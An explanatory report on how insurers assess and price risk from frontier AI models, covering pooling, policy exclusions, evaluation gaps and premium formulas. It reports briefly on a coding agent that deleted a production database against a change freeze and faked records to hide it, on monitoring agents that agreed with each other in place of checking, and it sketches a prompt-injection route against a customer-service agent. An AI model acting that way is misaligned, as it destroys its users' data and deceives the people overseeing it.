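# How insurers assess risk from frontier AI models: evaluation methods and their limits

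## How insurance prices a risk, and where AI models enter it

Insurance against AI risk pays for losses that AI systems cause, either to the business that runs the system or to outsiders who then sue that business. In one small early case, Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Later claims against companies that build or use AI run to millions and, in a few cases, billions. A business becomes a policyholder by paying an insurer a premium. Before selling a policy, the insurer decides whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price, which is called underwriting.

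Underwriters usually start from records of past claims. Few such records exist for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available, and the models change faster than claims accumulate. Insurers have therefore begun to look at tests of the AI systems themselves. The information they would need from those tests depends on how they set prices.

### Expected loss

An insurer estimates how often losses occur per unit of activity (frequency), how much each one costs (severity) and how much activity the policy covers (exposure). The product is the expected loss:

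expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

In an invented example, a retailer runs an AI agent that handles 200,000 customer conversations a year. One conversation in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected loss is 200,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $50,000, or $10,000 a year. The retailer will have no claims in about four years out of five, and in most of the other years it will have one, costing $50,000 on average.

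An insurer that charged only the $10,000 it expects to pay in claims would go out of business, so it adds loadings for overheads and sales costs, profit, and the capital it must hold against worse-than-average years. If it charges the retailer $14,000, claims will on average consume 71% of the premium, a proportion called the loss ratio. For a warehouse fire, insurers can estimate the frequency from decades of claims. Nobody has a comparable record for the one-in-a-million figure used for the retailer's agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating it from tests until claims data matures.

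### Why pooling needs independent losses

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 such retailers. It expects 200 claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total varies little from year to year. Even in the worst year out of 200, the insurer should see only about 240 claims, which cost $12 million, less than the $14 million the retailers pay in premiums. A loss that a portfolio should exceed only this rarely is called its probable maximum loss. Solvency rules in the European Union and the United States typically base an insurer's minimum capital on a one-in-200-year loss.

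Suppose instead that all the claims come from one fault in a model that every retailer uses. The fault has a 2% chance of surfacing in any year, and when it does, each retailer faces ten claims, for a total of 10,000 claims costing $500 million. The expected annual loss is still $10 million (2% of $500 million), but the probable maximum loss rises from $12 million to $500 million.

Selling more policies doesn't help when the retailers share a fault. In the independent pool, four times as many retailers would halve the size of the swings relative to the total, but in the pool with the shared fault, each new retailer brings in $14,000 and adds $500,000 to the losses in the same bad year. This is accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Real portfolios fall between the two cases, and an AI portfolio may be close to the shared-fault case because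 many AI products run on models from the same few companies.

### What makes a risk insurable

Independence is one of several conditions that insurers look for in a new kind of risk. The classic list comes from Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, who published it in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense his eight criteria into six:

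1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can assess their probability and severity.
3. Losses are independent, so that the law of large numbers operates.
4. The maximum possible loss has a bound.
5. There is a premium that both buyer and insurer can accept.
6. Losses do not come from intentional acts, and cover does not tempt the policyholder into carelessness (moral hazard).

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists nine criteria instead of six. It reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, assessed generative AI against them in October 2025 and found that it failed three, strained five and met one. The failures include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, which means that policyholders know more than insurers about their own AI use. The list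 of six doesn't treat information asymmetry as a separate criterion. CSIS considers it the most fundamental failure because the businesses with the riskiest systems are also the most eager to buy cover. CSIS inconsistently identifies the third failure, as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

On average loss, CSIS points to a spread of six orders of magnitude, from Air Canada's 812 dollars to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The examples in between are a $25 million deepfake fraud and a defamation suit that seeks $110 million from Google. These are different perils that an underwriter would keep apart, and each might have a fairly ordinary range of costs when priced separately.

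### Who carries the risk

The insurer, or carrier, issues the policy and pays the claim. It passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, which insures insurers and so collects risk from many portfolios. A broker looks for insurers willing to offer cover and negotiates the wording on the buyer's behalf. Marsh and Aon, two of the large brokers, are prominent in the argument over AI. Insurers that lack the technical knowledge to underwrite a risk commonly authorise a specialist firm, called a managing general agent, to do it for them. Armilla, which sells AI cover, is a managing general agent backed by two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which many separate insurers write business.

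A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which many products run, and its provider is the company that develops it and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployment is one AI system in use at one business, made up of the model and its instructions, tools, data and guardrails. Guardrails are safeguards that block or limit unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. One model can be used in thousands of deployments with very different risks. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that executes trades at a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both might use the same model and guardrails, but the probability and potential size of a claim would differ greatly.

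Risk is harder to pool among AI model providers than among companies that use their models. There are too few providers to form much of a pool, and any one of them could face claims from across the economy. Pooling may work for companies that use the models and software firms that build products on them, because there are many of both.

Contracts also leave much of the liability with these companies. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other providers offer comparable terms. The big providers defend customers against intellectual-property claims, but not against claims of defamation, discrimination or bodily injury. A retailer whose AI agent defames someone could recover at most a year's fees from the provider and would need its own insurance for the rest.

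### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues distinguish, by purpose, four kinds of test that an underwriter can use to examine a deployment. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model is given the same tasks, so scores can be compared between models and over time. A performance evaluation tests one deployment on inputs like those it will receive in normal use. For the retailer's agent, that could mean running several thousand realistic customer conversations and counting the wrong answers.

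Red teamers try to make a system fail so they can find its weaknesses and see how bad the result could be. For example, they might write prompts designed to make it violate its instructions. Chaos testing deliberately introduces faults into a complex system. A tester might corrupt the output of one agent in a group and watch whether the others contain the error or spread it.

### Silent cover and the exclusion forms

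A loss caused by an AI system today would most likely be claimed under a policy written without AI in mind. "Silent cover" refers to AI losses that an ordinary policy may have to pay because its wording neither names nor excludes them. National Law Review describes how cover could be disputed under each of the main types of business policy. Commercial general liability insurance pays for injury or damage from an "occurrence", meaning an accident, and an insurer may deny that harm from an AI system is one. Errors-and-omissions insurance covers mistakes in professional services, and an insurer may argue that relying on a machine's output is not a professional service. Employment policies are often unclear about whether they cover discrimination by an automated hiring tool. As a result, policyholders cannot be sure they are covered, and insurers may be carrying a risk they never charged for.

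Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered that every policy either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares that precedent with the present situation for AI. Trout and colleagues want regulators and market bodies to set a similar deadline for AI.

In the United States the clarification has so far come mostly as exclusion. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that much of the American market uses. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional forms on generative AI that insurers can attach to general liability policies:

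- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury, a category that takes in defamation.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

Some insurers have gone further with their own wording. According to CSIS, W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's assertion alone could be enough to remove cover.

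It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the same number of exclusions as "in force", but a count of filings can't show that. American insurers file their forms with state regulators and can then choose whether to use them. AIG, for example, adopts ISO's forms automatically but has stated that it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. Regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April 2026, so the option to exclude AI is widely available.

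The push to exclude AI has continued since then. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times in October 2026, reports that Verisk is weighing further exclusions for agentic AI, systems that plan and act with little supervision. The same month, Marsh wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh acts for insurance buyers, so its opposition is unsurprising. In mid-November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) still described the exclusions as spreading, through errors-and-omissions policies as well as general liability.

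### Affirmative cover and its limits

Affirmative cover, unlike silent cover, expressly insures a named AI risk. It is sold either as an addition to an existing cyber or liability policy or as a separate product, and TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports Aon's view that capacity for both remains limited. For example, Munich Re, a reinsurer that has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, offered policy limits (the most an insurer will pay under one policy) of up to $50 million as of October 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm where *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author, Cristian Trout, works, also offers up to $50 million, and Armilla offers up to $25 million.

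National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a new policy that the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. It covers incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output.

Buyers have to read the definitions closely, though. According to Bloomberg Law, some affirmative policies cover only a model that the policyholder has declared in advance and uses for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. A black-box exclusion, if read strictly, could deny coverage to most deployments of a foundation model, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

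Cover of $25 million may be plenty for a retailer with one customer-service agent, but it is very little for the companies that develop the models. Aon reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million for OpenAI's emerging AI risks, and Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that. George Lewin-Smith told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but at that scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Lewin-Smith runs Testudo, which sells AI insurance, but the reported limits support his claim. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive sets money aside for claims, but all of it comes from the parent.

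### How much of the exposure is silent

The most widely circulated figure in this market is that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI sits in silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, presents it as a finding of AIUC, and so does CSIS. But Trout and colleagues take the number from a 2026 fact sheet by Aon, and the Wall Street Journal also credits Aon. These sources therefore repeat a single estimate, which came from Aon, a broker, and was popularised by AIUC, a seller of AI cover. PYMNTS reports that some unnamed industry figures call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

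That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong. Affirmative policies are few and small, and most other business policies date from before the exclusions, so one would expect a large silent share. The estimate's precision is harder to believe. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collect little information about policyholders' use of AI. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the silent share is 90% or 60%.

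A percentage also doesn't show how large the total is. Estimates of the total, too, come from interested parties. Insurers specialising in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities run to tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars.

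## What an underwriter needs to know about an AI system, and who can find it out

An insurer that relies on tests because it has no claims history must first decide what it needs to learn from them. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, addressed this question in its June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Ed Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security, as saying that insurers want to know "how models fail, how often they fail, and whether those failures could be correlated".

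How an AI system fails largely determines what a claim costs, and its failure rate determines how often claims occur. Correlated failures create accumulation risk.

### Five gaps in current evaluation

Most published evaluations of AI models are benchmarks, and Gallagher Re considers them unfit for underwriting. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives the fullest account of its reasons, which come to five gaps:

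1. Benchmarks measure performance, not behaviour. A model with a high score may still invent facts, decide like cases differently or misread an instruction, and any of these can make its user liable.
2. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmark material itself, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
3. When developers all aim at the same narrow tests, their models come to behave alike, and a fault in one becomes likelier in the others.
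4. Current methods do not measure whether failures would hit many policyholders at once.
5. People can put practically anything into a deployed system, and a fixed set of guardrails can't cover it all.

An insurer could close the first gap for a single policyholder by commissioning a performance evaluation of their system. The fourth gap is much harder to close, because testing one deployment can't show how a thousand others would behave on the same day. The fifth would remain even if every benchmark were excellent, because it comes from making a system available to the public.

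Gallagher Re wants evaluators to test models with realistic and hostile inputs, and to repeat the tests as developers update the models. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker would have them measure hallucination rates (how often a model states something false as fact), how consistent a model's decisions are, how the model fails, and the potential for correlated failure. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest in better tests because it earns money when insurers feel confident enough to buy and sell AI liability cover, which it named earlier in 2026 as the next major growth area. But this interest gives it no obvious reason to invent faults in the present tests.

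### How AI agents fail

Trout and colleagues sort the failures of AI agents into four types, including reliability and alignment failures. In a reliability failure, a system that usually answers correctly sometimes doesn't, as when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In an alignment failure, the agent pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit was told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up.

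Security failures come from the new openings an agent gives attackers. An autonomous agent found a flaw in Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, and within two hours it could read and change the database, including the instructions that governed the AI. The fourth type of failure arises between agents. In one experiment, two agents each correctly judged the same scam to be fake, but they then agreed with each other instead of checking independently and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

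An insurer would look for different safeguards against each of these failures. Frequent testing on ordinary questions might have exposed the problem with the refund policy, but probably not the coding agent's failure, which happened in an unusual situation where the agent had far more power than it needed.

### The underwriter's questions

Trout and colleagues propose a list of questions for underwriters to ask about an agent, on top of the usual ones about revenue, industry and customers. Several concern how much the agent can do before a person intervenes. If an agent only recommends refunds, an employee has a chance to spot a mistake before the money is paid, which isn't possible if the agent pays them itself. Underwriters should ask how much human oversight there is, and ideally how often the overseers overrule the agent. An override rate close to zero could mean that the agent is nearly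 always right or that employees approve its decisions without reading them. An underwriter could find out which by having the business add some known errors to the decisions employees review.

An agent that deals with customers is also riskier than one that deals only with staff, because customers can sue and some will try to manipulate it. Risk rises too with how open-ended the use is and how much the system transforms its inputs. An agent that copies a delivery date from a table has fewer ways to go wrong than one that reads a customer's account and writes financial advice.

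The agent's tools and permissions set a limit on the damage. Trout and colleagues suggest asking staff about the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers:

- to process input from untrusted sources
- to see non-public data
- to communicate externally or make important internal changes

The retailer's agent from the earlier example would probably break this rule. It reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders and issues refunds, so a stranger could hide an instruction in a message that makes the agent act on someone else's account. The retailer could fix this by requiring an employee to approve refunds and any message sent outside the customer's own conversation.

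Questions about people may be among the most informative. The underwriter asks who is responsible for AI risk, what authority and track record they have, and whether they can explain the main safeguards on their company's agents. A manager who has never heard of the rule of two may have bought a good product with sensible defaults, but is unlikely to notice when someone changes those defaults.

Businesses often add a tool, rewrite the agent's instructions or move to a newer model during the policy year, so the insurer ends up covering a different system from the one it examined. The list therefore includes change management, meaning whether the business tracks versions and can show that it can restore an earlier one.

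Finally, the underwriter asks for logs of tests before launch and of incidents and near misses after it. These logs also matter for claims. Some insurers may want to exclude losses caused by a fault in the foundation model, but to apply that exclusion, a claims adjuster has to tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the way the business configured it. This is often impossible without proper logs.

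Trout and colleagues hope that answers of this kind will eventually feed a standard score for AI agents. Their precedent is the schedule ISO uses to score towns from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to put out fires. Points depend on emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. Property insurers throughout the market use the scores. The schedule descends from one written in 1915, so insurers have had a century of fires to check the weights against. Anyone writing an AI schedule today would have to guess how many points an override log is worth compared with an output filter.

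### One model in two deployments

The law firm's document summariser and the brokerage's trading agent, which Trout and colleagues compare, show why most of the questions concern the deployment. With some invented details, an underwriter's notes on the two might look like this:

| Question | Summaries for a law firm's staff | Trades at a brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent recommend or execute? | It drafts a summary | It places orders |
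| Which tools does it have? | Read access to case files | Market data, client accounts, order entry |
| When can a person catch a mistake? | Before a lawyer relies on the summary | After the trade |
| Who might bring a claim? | A client who received bad advice | Clients, trading partners, regulators |

Suppose each business gives its agent 100,000 documents a year, and the model misreads an important figure in one document out of 10,000. Each agent will make ten such errors a year. If the lawyers catch nine of them, one gets through. At the brokerage, all ten turn into orders before anyone looks. A test of the model alone would produce the same error rate for both businesses, but the brokerage has ten times as many errors with consequences, and their cost depends on the size of its orders.

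Similar models can also differ in risk because of their safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' frontier models. The models were similar in age and capability, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had much better safeguards than others.

The model's name is little help in estimating the retailer's own chance of a claim, but it still belongs on the application form. An insurer with 1,000 retailers on its books needs to know how many of them depend on the same model.

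### Why incident records do not yet give frequencies

The answers to these questions describe a risk, but an underwriter can't tell from them how many claims to expect. Several public databases now collect AI incidents, but they were built for other purposes and differ on what counts as an incident.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two of the best-known AI incident trackers. The AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports and public submissions, counts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated as an incident. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if the AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly, and classes events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards. The OECD's monitor groups related news articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may record the same event twice if newspapers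 return to the story after more than four days. This is presumably most likely for the best-publicised events.

Merging the databases and removing duplicates helps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) does this for three of them, which leaves 1,901 incidents. For each one, a coder identified the organisation that had provided or deployed the system by reading the record and the articles behind it, instead of trusting the databases' own labels. The paper also assigns each incident to one of 24 types of harm. An insurer would want both kinds of information, but 1,901 incidents across 24 types average only about 79 per type, and the groups would be smaller still if retailers were separated from banks or chatbots from vehicles.

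Public databases rarely if ever include the exact cost of an incident, as Trout and colleagues point out, so underwriters can't use them to estimate severity. They also don't record uneventful use, which underwriters need to estimate claim frequency. The retailer's claim frequency was one per million conversations, and estimating such a rate would require counting the 999,999 conversations in which nothing went wrong.

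Many failures never enter a database. A failing agent seldom crashes, and it may keep producing wrong but plausible answers that nobody notices. Businesses have little reason to publicise failures, and many disputes are settled privately. Insurers' own claims files only partly fill this gap. *AI Risk*, by the German insurer Allianz, reports that confirmed AI losses are still few, but that there are many others in which AI probably played a part that nobody can prove. For instance, nobody can tell from a convincing phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.

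Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in a 2026 study. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he found that recorded cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against treating these figures as actuarial estimates, because they also reflect the spread of AI, reporting habits and changes in what the databases cover. A retailer whose AI agent handles the same number of conversations as last year could face no more claims than before, even if the national total had risen by 60%.

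He found that the rate of physical harm in the OECD's data was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This comparison doesn't show how much an insurer would gain by requiring supervision, because the data contain only reported incidents and hazards, and the systems that run without supervision may also be those, such as vehicles, that can injure people.

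### An attempt to measure incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing measure of AI use. They used two indices for 2023 to 2025 to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, a rate that fell for decades while traffic grew.

The incident index averages four series. One counts generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database, and another counts lawsuits over generative AI, 173 in all. The other two come from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and include content moderation, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and businesses' spending on access to foundation models, which is given double weight. Each series is divided by its 2023 value, where one exists, so the averages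 show growth rather than absolute numbers.

By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times its 2023 level. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by about 80%. To see whether any single source was responsible for the fall, the team repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 calculations.

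The one exception matters more than that score suggests. It occurred when the team excluded both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. That left only the companies' disclosures, which contain very little data from 2023. Trout and colleagues reasonably treat the sharp rise in that version as an artefact of the missing data. But the exception also means that the fall depends on news reports and lawsuits, both of which may lag behind the harm. Journalists lose interest in chatbot errors as they become routine, and the team suspects that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

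Underreporting could explain the whole decline only if the 2025 records missed about four-fifths of the incidents that would have been recorded by 2023 standards. That is a large share, but nobody knows how many failures businesses keep to themselves. OpenAI's own data show a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This figure is imperfect too, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations.

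Trout and colleagues also argue that their result is conservative, because the companies' figures include prevented harms as well as harms that happened. But each series is measured against its own starting value, so a constant share of prevented harms would cancel out, and the result is conservative only if that share grew.

The index is meant to show only the direction of change, and it would be hard to use for anything else. It has three annual data points, most of its usage figures come from consumers, and it adds together banned accounts, copyright suits and chatbot errors. A decline in the ratio is encouraging, but the retailer's insurer needs the number of claims per million conversations, which the index doesn't include.

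Better records would need fields that the public databases lack, such as the model and its version, the estimated loss, the root cause and the relevant logs. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool such records from their own claims. American antitrust law allows this, but insurers that believe their data gives them a pricing advantage tend to keep it to themselves. Trout and colleagues expect that advantage to be short-lived because data about AI models soon goes out of date. CSIS proposes that the US standards agency NIST run an incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of mishaps and near misses while protecting the people who submit them. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and even then had no proper way to verify policyholders' security.

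### What an evaluator can see

Freddie Scarratt, who works on insurance technology at Gallagher Re, told The Royal Gazette that underwriters can either study lawsuits to estimate frequency and severity or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

Insurers that don't monitor a policyholder's systems directly usually rely on a questionnaire. Policyholders often answer incorrectly, some through misunderstanding and some on purpose, and their answers describe a single day in the year. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's market participants in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey by the consultancy Deloitte only one business in five claimed a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This gap suggests that underwriters should check how their policyholders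 manage AI risk, though it doesn't prove the underwriters wrong, because the surveys covered different businesses and insurers try to select the better ones.

How much an evaluator can check depends on their access. With the least access, they send messages to the system and read the replies, as a customer would. This is enough to count wrong answers. If the policyholder cooperates, the evaluator can also see the system's instructions, permissions and logs, and can work on a test copy that issues pretend refunds. They can then find out why an answer was wrong and whether the same cause would produce a more expensive mistake elsewhere.

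The developer has the deepest access to the model. This may include running it without its safeguards, reading its unedited reasoning, examining its internal parameters (the weights) or inspecting its training records. An evaluator would need some of this access to learn how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed, or whether two models share a fault because they share training data. The retailer only rents the model and doesn't have this access, so it can't grant it to an evaluator.

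Each increase in access also has drawbacks. Outsiders who can read the logs may see customers' personal data, and staff must spend time building a test copy. Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters compensate businesses for this with meaningfully lower premiums.

Testing also costs money. Risk & Insurance reports that a single run of the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, cost just under $5,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, more than a third of the retailer's hypothetical $14,000 premium. All insurers whose policyholders use that model could share the cost, but an evaluation of the retailer's own agent would be useful only to the retailer and its insurer.

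Model providers could supply some of this information more cheaply. They know which version of a model a business uses, whether the business has switched off the content filter, how often their safeguards block its requests, and which tools its agents call. Cyber insurers already get similar data from cloud companies, and can assess a small applicant's security from the outside in minutes. Trout and colleagues hope for similar arrangements with model providers, but expect high-risk deployments to need thorough human review for some time.

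### Restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that defenders needed time to repair their systems. Pocock calls restricted models like this one a fourth category of frontier model. Anyone can download an open-source or open-weight model (open-source models come with more of the material used to build them), and anyone who pays can use a proprietary model through its developer's service. The developer of a restricted model chooses who may use it.

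One public body outside Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Mythos and published its evaluation in the same month. It found that the model performed strongly on offensive cyber tasks. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports the firm's view that insurers need wider independent access than this to price the risk accurately. AISI's evaluation supports that view because it dealt with cyber capabilities. An underwriter could learn from it that Mythos was good at attacking software, but not how often it would give customers false information, such as an invented refund policy.

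Some observers have doubted that safety was the only motive for the restriction. One commentator told Insurance Times that the model was probably a genuine jump in capability, framed in a way that made Anthropic look responsible. He gave more weight to the reaction of banks and regulators, who were taking the model seriously, than to Anthropic's statements.

Pocock concludes from such restrictions that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Taken literally, this is too strong. Insurers have always sold cover for risks they could not measure well, by charging more and covering less, and Pocock himself predicts that they would add a loading for uncertainty. Trout and colleagues note that by the 1970s insurers priced nuclear power remarkably accurately with very little claims data. But those insurers relied on engineers' safety reports on the plants,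 so the precedent also supports Pocock's argument that insurers need independent evaluations.

Whether his conclusion holds also depends on the policyholder's connection to the model. If a Project Glasswing partner wanted to insure a system it ran using Mythos, the insurer could test that system through the partner's access, if Anthropic's terms allowed it. Several thousand realistic tasks would show how often the system failed in that business, even if no other outsider ever saw the model. The insurer would lack public test results for comparison and would struggle to judge rare failures, but a model with few users can harm few policyholders at once.

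### Models in the hands of attackers

A model can also raise an insurer's losses even if no policyholder uses it. If criminals obtain a model that finds software flaws quickly, claims may rise across all cyber policies, including those of businesses that use no AI. The insurer can't detect this risk by testing policyholders' deployments, because none of them use that model.

Gallagher Re compares the situation with the period before WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive cyberattacks of 2017 that used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. The broker identifies three conditions that made such campaigns worse: sophisticated attacks became easier to mount, automation let attackers reach more victims, and ransom payments became easier to collect. It believes that AI reproduces all three and adds speed. Risk & Insurance relays figures showing that the average time between the disclosure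 of a flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Installing security updates once a month would have protected a business well in 2018 but now leaves it badly exposed. An underwriter can check how quickly an applicant installs updates without access to Mythos.

Restricting one model may not keep the capability scarce for long. AISI found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same offensive cyber tests. Gallagher Re estimated that Chinese developers were only about six months behind American ones. Evaluators without access to Mythos could therefore learn a good deal about the threat from competing models.

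Insurers depend most on outside evaluators when assessing the risk of criminals misusing AI, since they have no policyholder who could give them access to the model. Even a complete evaluation would not show how often claims will occur. It could establish that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but the number of claims also depends on how many criminals get hold of the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price the criminal misuse of AI.

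### Who should do the testing

Businesses can buy tests from specialist firms. By some estimates, more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom alone check or certify AI systems. Few if any hold certification from the national accreditation body, so the quality of their work probably varies a great deal. A testing firm also loses little beyond some of its reputation if a system it approved later causes harm.

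Trout and colleagues consider insurers better placed to demand honest tests, because an insurer that accepts a careless test will pay the resulting claims. This argument is good for an insurer that keeps the risk, but weaker for a managing general agent, which typically earns commission on the premiums while the insurers behind it pay the claims. An agent that tests a system, advises the business on repairs and then sells it a policy has a reason to let the system pass. Many claims would eventually expose lax testing, but by then the agent might have sold policies for several years.

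Several of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which sells AI cover, so they have a stake in this argument. But the paper also recommends accrediting outside auditors, which would let an insurer rely on tests carried out by someone other than the policy's seller. A carrier or reinsurer could go further and ask for the full results instead of a pass mark, or repeat a sample of the tests itself.

Competition can also discourage insurers from testing thoroughly. When cover is plentiful and prices are falling, an insurer that insists on a week of testing may lose the customer to one that asks only for a two-page form. Common standards could prevent this by setting a minimum that every applicant has to meet. Pocock expects the market to treat a provider's size and brand as signs of safety if there are no usable evaluations. Insurers would then favour the models that most of their policyholders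 already use, which would concentrate the risk further.

Insurers also have reasons both to publish and to withhold what they find. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. An underwriter who discovers a dangerous fault in a popular product may require one customer to fix it while others keep using the faulty product. Trout and colleagues otherwise favour cooperation within the industry, but for this reason they want governments to require the disclosure of severe incidents.

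The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models also have reporting duties. Much of this information will go only to the authorities, so an underwriter may have to ask applicants for copies of their reports before offering terms.

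## How test results are turned into a premium

An underwriter with good test results for an AI agent still has to turn them into a price. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for this, which they call schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms multiply to give the expected loss, as in the retailer example. "Probability" here means the chance of a costly failure per unit of use, so it serves as the frequency. The next three terms raise or lower the expected loss to reflect the agent's design, its industry and the risk of many policyholders claiming at once. The division then turns this cost into a price. An insurer that wants to keep 10% of its premiums as profit divides by 0.9, so it charges $100 for every $90 of cost.

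### Where the numbers come from

Trout and colleagues estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations. The resulting failure rates resemble an actuarial table, but they come from simulations rather than past policy years.

Insurers estimate severity partly from older claims that didn't involve AI. A business whose chatbot reproduces a copyrighted article faces much the same legal exposure as one whose employee copied it, and the same is true of leaked records and bad financial advice. Insurers use red teaming to estimate the upper end of the range. If a red team attacks an agent for days and can't make it release customer data or send money to a stranger, the insurer can give less weight to the largest losses of those kinds.

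However, the formula uses an average cost, and a red team finds an extreme one. Suppose 99 errors cost $1,000 each and the hundredth costs $1 million. The average is about $11,000, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the large loss. If the large loss happened only once in 10,000 errors, the average would fall to about $1,100. A red team could show that a $1 million loss is possible, but not which of these averages is right. Its findings are therefore more useful for choosing a policy limit than for estimating the severity term.

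Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. But two companies with the same revenue can have very different exposure if one occasionally uses a model to summarise documents and the other runs agents across all its product lines. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly, for example by counting the requests a business sends to the model. Car insurers already do something similar with devices that record how people drive. Pricing by measured use would stop light users from subsidising heavy ones. Model providers could also supply anonymised summaries of the topics an agent's answers cover. These might show that a customer-support agent has started giving financial advice, which raises the risk even if the number of conversations stays the same.

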